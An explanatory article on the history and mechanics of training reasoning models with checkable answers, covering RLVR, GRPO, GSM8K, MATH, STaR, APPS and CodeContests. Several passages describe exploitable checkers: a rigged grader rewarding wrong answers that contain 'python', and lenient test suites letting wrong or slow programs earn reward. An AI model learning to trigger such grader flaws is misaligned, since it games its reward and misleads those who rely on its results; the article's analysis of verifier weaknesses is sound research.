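# Math and code problems with checkable answers, and their part in the arrival of reasoning models

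## How does a checkable answer train a model to reason?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, chiefly by reward, to write a long series of intermediate steps before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are the best-known early examples. The training relies on checkable problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a fixed program can mark right or wrong without human judgement.

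Every reasoning model begins as a base model. Developers train a neural network on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word) as well as possible. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its method, reports that the company's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A base model continues whatever text it receives. If it receives a math problem, it will often write something that looks like a solution, because its training text contained many solutions, and sometimes that solution will be correct.

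Language models solve more problems when they write down the intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. By 2022 researchers had found that a few worked examples in the prompt, or just the words "Let's think step by step", could get a model to write these steps and score higher. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one, so the chain works rather like scratch paper. However, prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so getting better chains from the same model takes further training.

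Developers can train a model to reason by imitation or by reinforcement learning. For imitation, they collect questions with full written solutions and raise the probability that the model will reproduce those solutions. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes several data sets that research groups built for this purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, receives a number (the reward) for each, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Chatbot developers had used reinforcement learning for some years, with rewards from a second model that estimated which reply people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, replaced that second model with a function that verifies the answer, and introduced the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The practice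 is older than the name, and *Tulu 3* describes RLVR as a simplified form of earlier methods in which models learned from their own successful solutions.

### The training loop

RLVR repeats one short cycle a very large number of times.

1. The training program takes a problem from the collection and gives it to the model.
2. The model writes several solutions. It picks each token partly at random, so the solutions differ.
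3. The checker, the fixed program that does the marking, looks at the result of each solution and returns a reward, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the successful solutions become more probable and the failed ones less so.

The reward depends only on the final answer, but training adjusts the probability of every token that led to it, so rewarding correct answers can improve the reasoning. A habit such as rechecking a calculation appears somewhat more often in solutions that end correctly, so over many problems training makes it more likely. Training can also reinforce faulty steps, because a solution that reaches the right answer through one still earns the full reward.

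DeepSeek tested this loop with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no worked solutions to imitate. Each training step used 32 problems with 16 solutions apiece, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million solutions. The model's share of correct answers on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought also grew steadily longer, although the reward did not depend on length. DeepSeek attributes much of the result to the base model, saying it had been trained on enough mathematics and code to produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

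### What does the marking

An answer matcher checks problems whose answer is a number or a short expression. It extracts the final answer, which the prompt usually asks the model to put in a box, standardizes the notation and compares the result with the answer key. Its typical mistake is rejecting a correct answer written in an unexpected form. In one case from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), the key to a probability question was 448/15625, and the matcher rejected the equal decimal 0.028672. Over 500 problems, that matcher wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested four matcher configurations on rewritten answers mathematically identical to the key, and acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% depending on the configuration.

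A test suite does the same job for programs. It runs the submitted code on a set of inputs, compares the outputs with the expected ones and often enforces a time limit. Any code that passes counts as correct, so no reference program is needed. Test suites tend to be too lenient, because a wrong program can pass when no test exposes its fault. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks, as an example. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%.

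A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof, which a person or model writes in a language such as Lean. It needs no answer key, only a formal statement of what the proof must establish. Lean can verify that a proof establishes this statement, but not that the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind. Gupta and Joshi mention an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings, 398 of them with mechanical proof; some statements were vacuous and others impossible to prove. DeepSeek left proofs in ordinary language out of its training problems because their correctness is hard to determine.

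Random grading errors do less damage in training than one might expect. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the problems. A model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues made the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks reward wrong answers that contained the word "python". Training with this checker ended with 0.6% of answers correct, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

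### Why an answer key costs less than a worked solution

The answer key for a math problem is a single short string. DeepSeek's math problems averaged 122 tokens, and their answers were numbers, expressions or equations. The examples of written mathematical reasoning that the company assembled for its models to imitate averaged about 6,100 tokens. People who set exams and contests already have to write answer keys to mark the entries, so collecting keys mostly means gathering existing ones.

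Worked solutions as detailed as a model would need are much rarer. People who write up a solution tend to leave out the false starts and the checks, and DeepSeek gives this as one reason why human-written answers can hold a model back. Detailed solutions also take a lot of work to make. Early in its training, R1 imitated a small set of readable reasoning examples. To make this set, human annotators rewrote some examples in a more natural style, a language model generated more by following them, and people verified the results.

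An answer key can also be used for longer than a worked solution, which shows only one method. The same key can be used to check a model's ten-thousandth attempt as well as its first, whatever method the model uses. But the key contains no information about method, so the model has to find one itself, which it can do only if some of its attempts succeed.

### From marks to updates

The standard rule for turning marks into changes in the model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Their rewards still came from a trained verifier, a model that has learned to estimate whether a solution is right; for R1-Zero DeepSeek put checkers in its place. The difficulty GRPO addresses is that a raw reward says little without something to compare it with, because a correct answer to an easy problem is no news. The older method,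 proximal policy optimization, obtained the comparison from an additional model about as large as the one in training. GRPO uses the average reward of the group of solutions to the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) ÷ std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards of the n solutions, and std is the standard deviation of those rewards, which measures their spread around the mean. Aᵢ is the advantage of solution i, which sets whether the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of every token in that solution, and how strongly.

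Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, about −0.58. A positive advantage pushes a solution's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The two effects balance, since 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 are both about 3.5. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a solution's probability, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

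Training reinforces correct solutions most strongly when they are rare. When solutions are marked only right or wrong, the advantage of a correct one is the square root of the ratio of wrong to right solutions, according to *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026). If one solution in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.65, but if seven are correct, each gets only +0.38.

### Why problems must match the model

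If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward and the mean are 0, so each difference in the formula is 0. The differences are also 0 if all eight are right, because every reward and the mean are 1. In both cases, the model uses computing power to write eight solutions that don't change its parameters.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves more generally that the update from one problem points from the wrong solutions towards the right ones, and that its size scales with the standard deviation of the marks. In a group of eight solutions, the standard deviation is 0.5 when four are right, 0.433 when two are, 0.33 when one is, and 0 when none or all are. The result is exact for the first update on a fresh group, leaving out the limit and the penalty.

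If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the solve rate, then the chance that a group of n solutions is unanimous, either all correct or all wrong, is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for groups of 8, 16 (the size DeepSeek used for R1-Zero) and 64 (the size Shao and colleagues used).

| Solve rate on the problem | No signal, groups of 8 | No signal, groups of 16 | No signal, groups of 64 |
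|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% or 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 5% or 95% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 20% or 80% | 16.8% | 2.8% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Larger groups of attempts make some hard problems usable for training, but they require more computing. No group size helps with a problem that the model never solves. *DRIFT* (2026), which describes a method for routing problems by difficulty, treats solve rates between 20% and 80% as the useful range.

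Many problems in real collections fall outside that band. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, based on 64 attempts at each problem. In groups of eight attempts, 44% of the problems would give no signal. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and solved 7.2% every time. These figures describe one fixed model, and a stronger one would get no signal from a different set of problems.

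Harder problem sets leave the model with more problems for which it has no correct attempt to learn from. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that a model with ordinary GRPO training solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems within 16 tries. The paper's method gives the model the opening of a reference solution and lets it finish, which makes many of the unsolved problems learnable but requires worked solutions, not just final answers. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that a larger share of problems with no correct attempt went together with lower test performance relative to a competing method (a correlation of −0.86). This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with a model learning nothing from problems it never solves.

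The right level of difficulty also changes as the model improves. As training succeeds, most groups become almost entirely correct and the training signal fades, an effect that *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) traces to the same formula. GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, can thus be useful for training one model and almost no use for training its successor. The checkable problems that matter to developers are therefore the ones their current model solves only some of the time.

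OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Answer keys, automatic judges for programming contests and proof checkers were all much older, and GRPO had been public since February 2024. DeepSeek wrote that the key to its results was "hard reasoning questions, a reliable verifier, and sufficient computational resources", which together drew out potential already present in the base model. Any one of these might have been the last to arrive. This leaves open whether the supply of checkable problems determined when reasoning models appeared, or whether ideas, computing power or better base models did.

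## What did GSM8K and MATH offer that earlier math problem sets did not?

GSM8K and MATH, both released in 2021, offered far more varied problems than the big earlier sets, more reliable answers, and a worked solution in ordinary language for every problem. MATH is also much harder than school exercises. The two sets hold only about 21,000 problems between them, while researchers had already assembled several hundred thousand math word problems by 2020, nearly all with a final answer that a program could check.

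### The sets before 2021

The sets of 2014 were small, with a few hundred problems each in AddSub (addition and subtraction stories) and Alg514 (algebra problems). The problems came with equations but no explanations, because programs of that period typically picked an equation template, filled in numbers from the text and passed the result to an equation solver. Larger sets followed from 2016. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues reviewed most of them in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), when they built GSM8K at OpenAI.

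| Set | Year | Problems | Form of solution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub, Alg514 | 2014 | A few hundred each | Equations | Very small |
| Dolphin18K | 2016 | 18,000 | Equations or final answers | No written steps |
| Math23K | 2017 | 23,162, in Chinese | Equations | No written steps |
| AQuA-RAT | 2017 | About 100,000 | Written explanations, multiple choice | Near-copies, faulty explanations |
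| MathQA | 2019 | 37,200, taken from AQuA-RAT | Short programs of operations | Inconsistencies in about 30% |
| Ape210K | 2020 | 210,000, in Chinese | No written steps | No written steps |
| ASDiv | 2020 | 2,300 | No written steps | Small, and most problems need few steps |

The lack of explanations in some earlier sets was a serious fault only because researchers at the time trained models by imitation. Cobbe and colleagues left Ape210K out of their experiments because it lacked explanations and was in Chinese. RLVR needs only the answer, which the sets with bare equations provided. The usual score for Math23K is already a form of answer matching, since it is the share of problems for which the model's equation gives the right value. *Analogical Math Word Problems Solving with Enhanced Problem-Solution Association* (2022) also uses this score. Some of these sets were therefore better suited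 to training reasoning models than they seemed.

AQuA-RAT had more serious flaws. DeepMind researchers built it for *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), starting with 34,202 multiple-choice questions in the style of graduate admission tests, many of which websites had published with explanations. They then showed crowd workers five of these questions at a time and asked them to choose one and write a similar one, which produced another 70,318. Some workers wrote new problems on the same topic, but others changed little more than the numbers, and a few copied questions from the web, against the instructions. The researchers removed near-copies of the 500 test and development questions from the training set by hand but left the other near-copies in.

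Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) reported in *MathQA* that crowd workers who altered a question did not always alter the explanation to match, so some solutions in the set were wrong. Other explanations contained few or none of the steps needed. They tried to repair a usable part of the set by rewriting solutions as programs built from 58 operations, such as addition or the area of a square. They first tried to derive the programs automatically from the explanations, but only 61% of the problems passed a human check. They then had crowd workers assemble each program one operation at a time, on a platform that accepted a program only if its result was very close to the answer key.

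Human validators approved 94.64% of the programs that crowd workers wrote for MathQA, but Cobbe and colleagues cite a later study that found inconsistencies in around 30% of the dataset. The platform's acceptance rule may explain part of the gap, because a worker given a wrong answer key or a confusing question could still submit a program that reached the required number without following the problem's story.

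None of this explains why the models of 2017 did so badly. On AQuA-RAT's five-option test questions, three standard neural networks scored between 20.2% and 20.8%, about the same as random guessing. The same paper's own network, which could call operations such as division or factorials while it wrote an explanation, reached 36.4% after training on the same noisy problems, so the data did contain something to learn. These networks were small, with two layers of 200 units, and did not start from a large language model. Even the best one mostly solved problems that take one or two operations. Reinforcement learning would have had little to work with in 2017, because the models' correct answers were mostly lucky guesses.

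### How OpenAI wrote and checked GSM8K

GSM8K (GSM stands for grade school math) contains about 8,500 word problems, 7,500 for training and the rest for testing. They take two to eight steps and need only basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. She bakes 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem in the set.

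Freelancers from Upwork wrote the first thousand problems and solutions in GSM8K, and the data-labelling company Surge AI organized the writing of the rest. OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model GPT-3 generated seed questions, which the writers could use unchanged, adapt or ignore. OpenAI told them to explain each solution as fully as possible, in their own style, and not to reuse a setting or template. It also scored each pair of problems for similarity and gave the writers feedback based on the scores. These measures were a response to sets like AQuA-RAT, where a model might score well only because it had seen the same questions with other numbers.

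After collection, workers solved every problem again, and nobody received a problem they had written. Where the new answer disagreed with the original, OpenAI fixed or discarded the problem. It then repeated the check on a smaller sample and still found disagreements on 1.7% of the problems. Cobbe and colleagues use this figure to estimate the share of problems with serious errors or ambiguities, and they acknowledge that subtler errors may be more common. The check covers only final answers, so an explanation with a bad step and a correct answer could pass, though this matters little for training with an answer key.

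OpenAI also chose GSM8K's difficulty on purpose. Cobbe and colleagues thought MATH was too hard to measure progress with the models they had, so they wanted problems that were difficult for GPT-3 but that it could sometimes solve.

### Training a verifier on right and wrong answers

The paper compares two ways to get better answers from GPT-3 models, mainly one with 6 billion parameters and one with 175 billion. The baseline was fine-tuning, which means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, in this case the GSM8K training problems with their written solutions. The fine-tuned model then gave one answer to each test problem. Larger models did better, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Extending the trend, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, more than 50,000 times as many as the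 largest GPT-3 has.

The alternative was to let the model try many times and train a verifier to pick the best attempt:

1. OpenAI fine-tuned a generator on the training problems and solutions for two passes through the data.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. The verifier trained on these marked solutions.
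4. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 new solutions and the verifier chose the one it scored as most likely to be correct.

The generator was trained for only two passes through the data because longer training made its solutions too similar. The share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few passes and then fell, although the accuracy of its single best guess kept improving.

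With the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model without one. With few training problems the verifier did not help, apparently because it memorized the correct answers before it learned to recognize correct reasoning. Generating more solutions per test problem improved scores up to about 400 solutions. Beyond that, scores began to fall, which Cobbe and colleagues attribute to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggests that the verifier often relied on fairly crude cues and did not check the work line by line.

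OpenAI also tested how much the intermediate steps contribute. Its 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the test problems when fine-tuned to write out its steps before the answer, and 5.2% when fine-tuned to give the answer alone.

In this experiment a fixed program marked about 750,000 of the model's own solutions, which is very close to the reward step of RLVR. But OpenAI used the marks to train the verifier, not the generator, so the model still had to make 100 attempts at every new question. Proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that could reward the generator directly, had existed since 2017, and its first author, John Schulman, also co-wrote the GSM8K paper. The paper reports only fine-tuning and verification, so it doesn't show whether direct reward would have worked with the models of 2021.

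### MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) had introduced a set of much harder problems seven months earlier. It has 12,500 problems, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, from American high-school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Many of them were available on the website of Art of Problem Solving, a company that serves young competitors. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, and are rated for difficulty from 1 to 5. The opening questions of a contest for younger pupils are often level 1, and Invitational problems are level 5. Standard school methods are not enough to solve most of the problems, and the solver has to find the right idea first.

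Hendrycks and colleagues also made MATH easy to grade. Each solution ends with the answer in a box, where an answer matcher can find it. The answers follow fixed conventions, such as writing probabilities as simplified fractions and polynomials from the highest power down. The matcher ignores spaces and missing units, and treats common equivalents such as 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. A short script could therefore check the answers, whereas earlier researchers who wanted problems this difficult had mostly turned to formal proofs, which need special software and a formal language.

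The first scores on MATH were low. GPT-2 models, small predecessors of GPT-3, got between 5.4% and 6.9%, and the best of them solved about 15% of the level 1 problems and 4% of level 5. GPT-3, given a few solved examples in the prompt, got 3.0% with 13 billion parameters and 5.2% with 175 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A computer science doctoral student who does not like mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and made arithmetic errors on the other two.

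Writing out the steps lowered accuracy on MATH, the opposite of the GSM8K result. The largest GPT-2 model scored 6.9% when it gave the answer directly and 5.3% when it wrote a full solution first. The difference between the two results probably comes from how often the steps are right. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that one mistake derails everything the model writes after it. OpenAI's model was four times larger, had a calculator for the arithmetic, and faced far easier problems, so more of its solutions would have reached the end without a mistake. A chain of thought helps only if the model already gets most individual steps right. Even when a GPT-2 model was given the whole reference solution except the final answer, it answered correctly only about 40% of the time.

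From these scores, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40% on MATH if nothing changed except size, and they concluded that the field needed new methods. They also found that better training data could make up for smaller size. They first trained the GPT-2 models on a second collection, which contained over 100,000 exercises from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million generated by scripts. After this training, a model with 0.1 billion parameters did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that had not been trained on the collection.

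Less than three years later, a model with 7 billion parameters scored 51.7%. Much of that gain came from training on mathematical web text, and some from using answer keys.

### STaR: learning from one's own correct solutions

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on its own reasoning, using an answer key to decide which reasoning to keep. They worked with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and a large set of questions that had answers but no explanations. The method repeats four steps.

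1. The researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model writes a chain of thought and an answer for every question.
2. A program compares the answers with the key and keeps only the chains that end correctly.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the researchers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for a chain that leads to it. If the model succeeds, they keep the chain and delete the hint. They call this rationalization.
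4. They fine-tune the original model on all the chains they have kept, and the improved model starts the next round.

The rounds continue until the score stops rising. Each round trains afresh from the original model, to avoid overfitting.

Zelikman and colleagues point out that this approximates reinforcement learning. With rewards of 1 and 0, the direction in which training should move the parameters to increase the expected reward is

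∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(r̂ᵢ, ŷᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a question, yᵢ its correct answer, and r̂ᵢ and ŷᵢ the model's chain and answer. E is the average over the model's possible attempts. The term 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the sum leaves out wrong attempts, just as STaR discards them. STaR therefore makes successful chains more probable but never directly makes failed ones less probable, as GRPO does with its negative advantages. STaR also takes only the model's most probable chain for each question, whereas DeepSeek later sampled 16 at random.

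On GSM8K, GPT-J solved 3.1% of the test problems when the prompt contained worked examples with steps. Fine-tuning it to give the answer alone raised this to 5.8%, and STaR reached 10.7%. But STaR got usable chains from only 28.7% of the training problems, even after 36 rounds and another 10 with rationalization. The other 5,300 or so problems contributed nothing because the model never solved them. Rationalization is meant to make such problems usable, but it supplied only 0.5% of the training set.

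OpenAI's result from the year before allows a rough comparison. When they gave only the answer, the two 6-billion-parameter models scored about the same, 5.8% for GPT-J and 5.2% for OpenAI's. OpenAI's model reached 20.6% after training on thousands of human-written solutions, while GPT-J reached 10.7% using STaR, with a handful of examples and an answer key. The comparison is unfair to STaR because OpenAI's model also had a calculator. Still, training with an answer key seems to have produced a good part of the gain from written solutions, with a small fraction of the writing.

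STaR did better on questions that suited the model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, GPT-J went from 36.6% to 72.5%, nearly matching the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 model 30 times its size. But guessing gets a fifth of such questions right, so the method also kept some poor reasoning, including chains that simply asserted that the question implied the answer.

They also tried to find more correct chains by sampling more randomly, but this made the results worse. More of the right answers came from wrong reasoning, and on addition problems the model's working gradually turned into nonsense. The method also could not start with a weak model such as GPT-2, which made no progress even on arithmetic. Three of the later ingredients (an answer key, the model's own attempts and repeated training on the successes) were thus in place by March 2022, but models that solved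 enough of the problems to learn from them were scarce.

### The DeepSeekMath run

By February 2024, Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek had a base model with 7 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-J, that solved 64.2% of GSM8K and 36.2% of MATH before any training on solutions. They credit its training on mathematical web pages and, before that, on code. Training the model to imitate 776,000 worked examples then raised the scores to 82.9% and 46.8%.

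In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote 64 solutions of at most 1,024 tokens to each of around 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. The two training sets together contain only about 15,000 problems, so most of the questions must have been variants, repeats or related questions from other collections. The verifier that supplied the rewards had learned from solutions that a program had marked against the answer keys, so the rewards ultimately depended on those keys. OpenAI's 2021 experiment had also trained its verifier this way, but here the generator learned from the verifier's scores.

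| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (school problems, in Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (school problems, in Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

The MATH score put a small open model close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, which scored 52.9%. The gains on the Chinese tests are more informative. The reinforcement learning used only English questions, so the model had learned something more general than the answers to its practice problems.

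Shao and colleagues also tested what the training had changed by having the model try each test problem many times. They counted how often a majority vote among the attempts gave the right answer, and how often at least one attempt did. Training improved the majority vote but not the chance of at least one success, so the model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve but did not start to solve new ones. They suggest this may be because every training question came from the earlier imitation stage. The cap of 1,024 tokens can't have helped either, since it left little room for the long chains, with false starts and corrections, that DeepSeek-R1-Zero later produced.

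A comparison on a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model shows what had improved since STaR. Training only on correct solutions from the starting model, roughly one round of STaR, gave the weakest result. Drawing new solutions from the model as it changed did clearly better, especially late in training. GRPO, which also makes wrong solutions less probable, did better still. But the GRPO run also used the trained verifier's score instead of the program's right-or-wrong mark, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

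The run therefore had an algorithm that DeepSeek would reuse for R1, plenty of answer keys and a capable small model, and the model gained about five points on each English test. If answer keys for school and contest problems had been all that was missing, the gain should have been much larger. Shao and colleagues planned to try unfamiliar questions, better ways of searching for solutions and more reliable rewards.

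### GSM8K and MATH today

GSM8K was close to its ceiling by early 2024. GPT-4 scored 92.0% and Google's Gemini Ultra 94.4%, and perhaps 1.7% of the problems are defective. MATH lasted a little longer, but in 2026 researchers mostly use it to check their own training runs. For example, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, use 500 MATH test problems, known as MATH-500, to decide which saved version of a model to keep. They exclude MATH-500 from their average score, which is based on contest problems and other harder tests, and they don't use GSM8K as a test at all.

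Contamination has made old test scores harder to trust. Huang and colleagues compared the problem sets now used for RLVR with 14 mathematical benchmarks and found 36,148 training problems that match test problems. Many differ from the test versions only in formatting, so a filter for identical text misses them. The team counted only very close matches and thinks the true number is probably higher.

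Researchers now test models on problems that strong school competitors would find hard. *MathNet* (2026) has 30,676 olympiad-level problems with expert-written solutions, from 47 countries and in 17 languages. When it appeared that April, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% of its problems and GPT-5 solved 69.3%. Five years earlier, the best model had solved 6.9% of MATH, which is much easier.

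## Why did decades of programming contest problems not produce reasoning models sooner?

Until about 2021, language models solved so few contest problems that a marking program had almost no correct solutions to reward. As models improved, the lack of tests became a problem. Contest websites had published tens of thousands of problems and millions of attempts at them, but they kept many of the full tests private. Researchers had to rebuild those tests before they could train on the problems.

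### How an online judge reaches a verdict

Stanford University marked students' programs automatically in 1961, and Texas A&M University hosted the first International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in 1970, according to *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017). An online judge is a website that automatically runs anyone's submitted program against hidden tests and returns a verdict.

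The first online judge to become popular worldwide belonged to the University of Valladolid (UVa) in Spain. A student, Ciriaco García de Celis, had the first version running in November 1995, and the university opened the site to the public in April 1997 with about a hundred problems. By September 2007 it had received 5.9 million programs from some 63,000 users, according to *Competitive Learning in Informatics* (Revilla, Manzoor and Liu, 2008). SPOJ followed in 2004, and Codeforces and LeetCode in 2010. AtCoder, a Japanese site, also became a major source of problems. By June 2017 a judge at Beijing Normal University gave its users access to more than 50,000 problems by forwarding their programs to 24 other sites.

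Judges differ in detail, but Wasik and colleagues describe a common procedure.

1. The judge compiles the submitted program, if its language requires this, and confirms that it can run.
2. It runs the program on each test, within limits on time and memory.
3. It returns "accepted" if the program passes every test. Otherwise it usually returns the first failure, such as a wrong answer, a crash or an exceeded time limit.

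The time limit is a large part of the difficulty. One Codeforces problem of medium difficulty gives two strings of letters and asks whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. Each string can have 100,000 letters, and the program has two seconds. A program that compares every letter of one string with every letter of the other could need 10 billion steps, far too many for the time limit. One that reads each string once, starting from the end, needs about 200,000. Both programs solve short strings correctly and almost instantly, so only a long test input can show that the first is too slow.

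Contest problems were well matched to the people who attempted them. The UVa online judge accepted about 30% of submissions, a success rate that would also suit reinforcement learning, but language models' success rate was far lower.

### What the contest sites made public

Contest sites publish problem statements, usually with one or more example inputs and outputs. Codeforces also lets visitors read other people's accepted and rejected submissions, and it shows the hidden tests once a contest is over. However, Li, Choi and colleagues found in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) that it does not fully display tests longer than about 400 characters. The long tests, which catch slow programs, are therefore missing.

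Training a model produces too many programs for researchers to send to an online judge, so a laboratory needs the tests on its own machines. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 5.3 million solutions to problems of all kinds, close to the number of programs the UVa judge received in its first decade.

### APPS: problems that models could not solve

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from Codeforces, AtCoder, Kattis and Codewars for *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*. The collection included 131,777 tests and 232,421 human-written programs. Some problems require little more than counting the vowels in a string, while 1,361 are at the level of advanced school and university competitions. The team split the problems equally between training and testing and built one system to mark programs for problems from all four sites.

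The best model in the APPS study was GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters that was trained on the human solutions before testing. It solved 3.9% of the introductory problems, 0.57% of the interview-level problems and none of the competition problems. GPT-3, which was given a few examples but not trained on APPS, solved 0.06% overall. OpenAI's Codex, which was trained on public code but not on APPS, did about as well as GPT-Neo. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Codex often produced correct solutions that were too slow to pass.

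Scores like these give reinforcement learning almost no signal. GPT-Neo solved 1.12% of the test problems overall. Even if its successes had been spread evenly across problems, all 16 attempts would have been wrong in about 84% of groups of 16. The real share would have been higher, because the successes were concentrated on the easy problems.

Partial credit, like the points the International Olympiad in Informatics gives contestants for each test they pass, may not have been a way around this. GPT-Neo passed 6.5% of the tests on competition problems but solved none of the problems, so many of the passes probably came from easy inputs and lucky guesses. Rewarding those passes would have taught the model to collect easy points, which may not lead towards a full solution.

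The training problems also had few tests, roughly five each on average. The 5,000 test problems averaged 21.2 tests each, or about 106,000 in total, which left about 26,000 for the 5,000 training problems.

Hendrycks and colleagues knew that wrong programs could pass a short test suite. They inspected the GPT-Neo programs that had passed problems with only two tests and found that 8 of the 12 were wrong. With three tests, 1 of 6 was wrong. They divided these errors by the total number of such problems, 890 and 765, and concluded that fewer than 1% of the results were affected. That is a fair way to judge a benchmark score, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from the programs that pass, so the relevant figure is the share of those programs that were wrong, 8 of 12 for problems with two tests.

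### CodeRL: an early attempt to train on test results

In *CodeRL* (2022), Le, Wang and colleagues at Salesforce tried to train a model on test results. They first trained CodeT5, a code model with 770 million parameters, on human solutions to the APPS training problems. The model then wrote its own programs, and the researchers ran them against the tests. They also trained a second network as a verifier, called the critic, to predict whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass. The critic's estimates determined how strongly training reinforced each token, which gave the model some feedback even on programs that failed.

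The finished model solved just under 3% of the APPS test problems on the first attempt. That was a good result at the time, but far too low for contest problems to be productive training material.

One limit was the model, CodeT5, which was small even by the standards of 2022 and rarely wrote a correct program to learn from. The training problems also had few tests, so some of the programs that passed would have been wrong. CodeT5 wrote its programs directly, without a chain of thought, so rewards could improve its code but could not teach it to work through a problem first.

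### CodeContests and AlphaCode

DeepMind had far more computing power for AlphaCode, which it presented in early 2022. Li and colleagues built its CodeContests dataset from Codeforces and two earlier datasets. One was Project CodeNet, IBM's 2021 archive of about 14 million submissions to AtCoder and another Japanese online judge. CodeContests has 13,328 training problems, averaging more than 900 human submissions each. Most of these submissions are wrong and labeled as such.

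To check how reliable the tests were, the team took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and examined one accepted program for each by hand. They did the same for APPS.

| Tests | Accepted programs that were wrong | Accepted programs that were wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 60% | 70% |
| CodeContests, original tests | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after generating tests and filtering problems | 4% | 46% |

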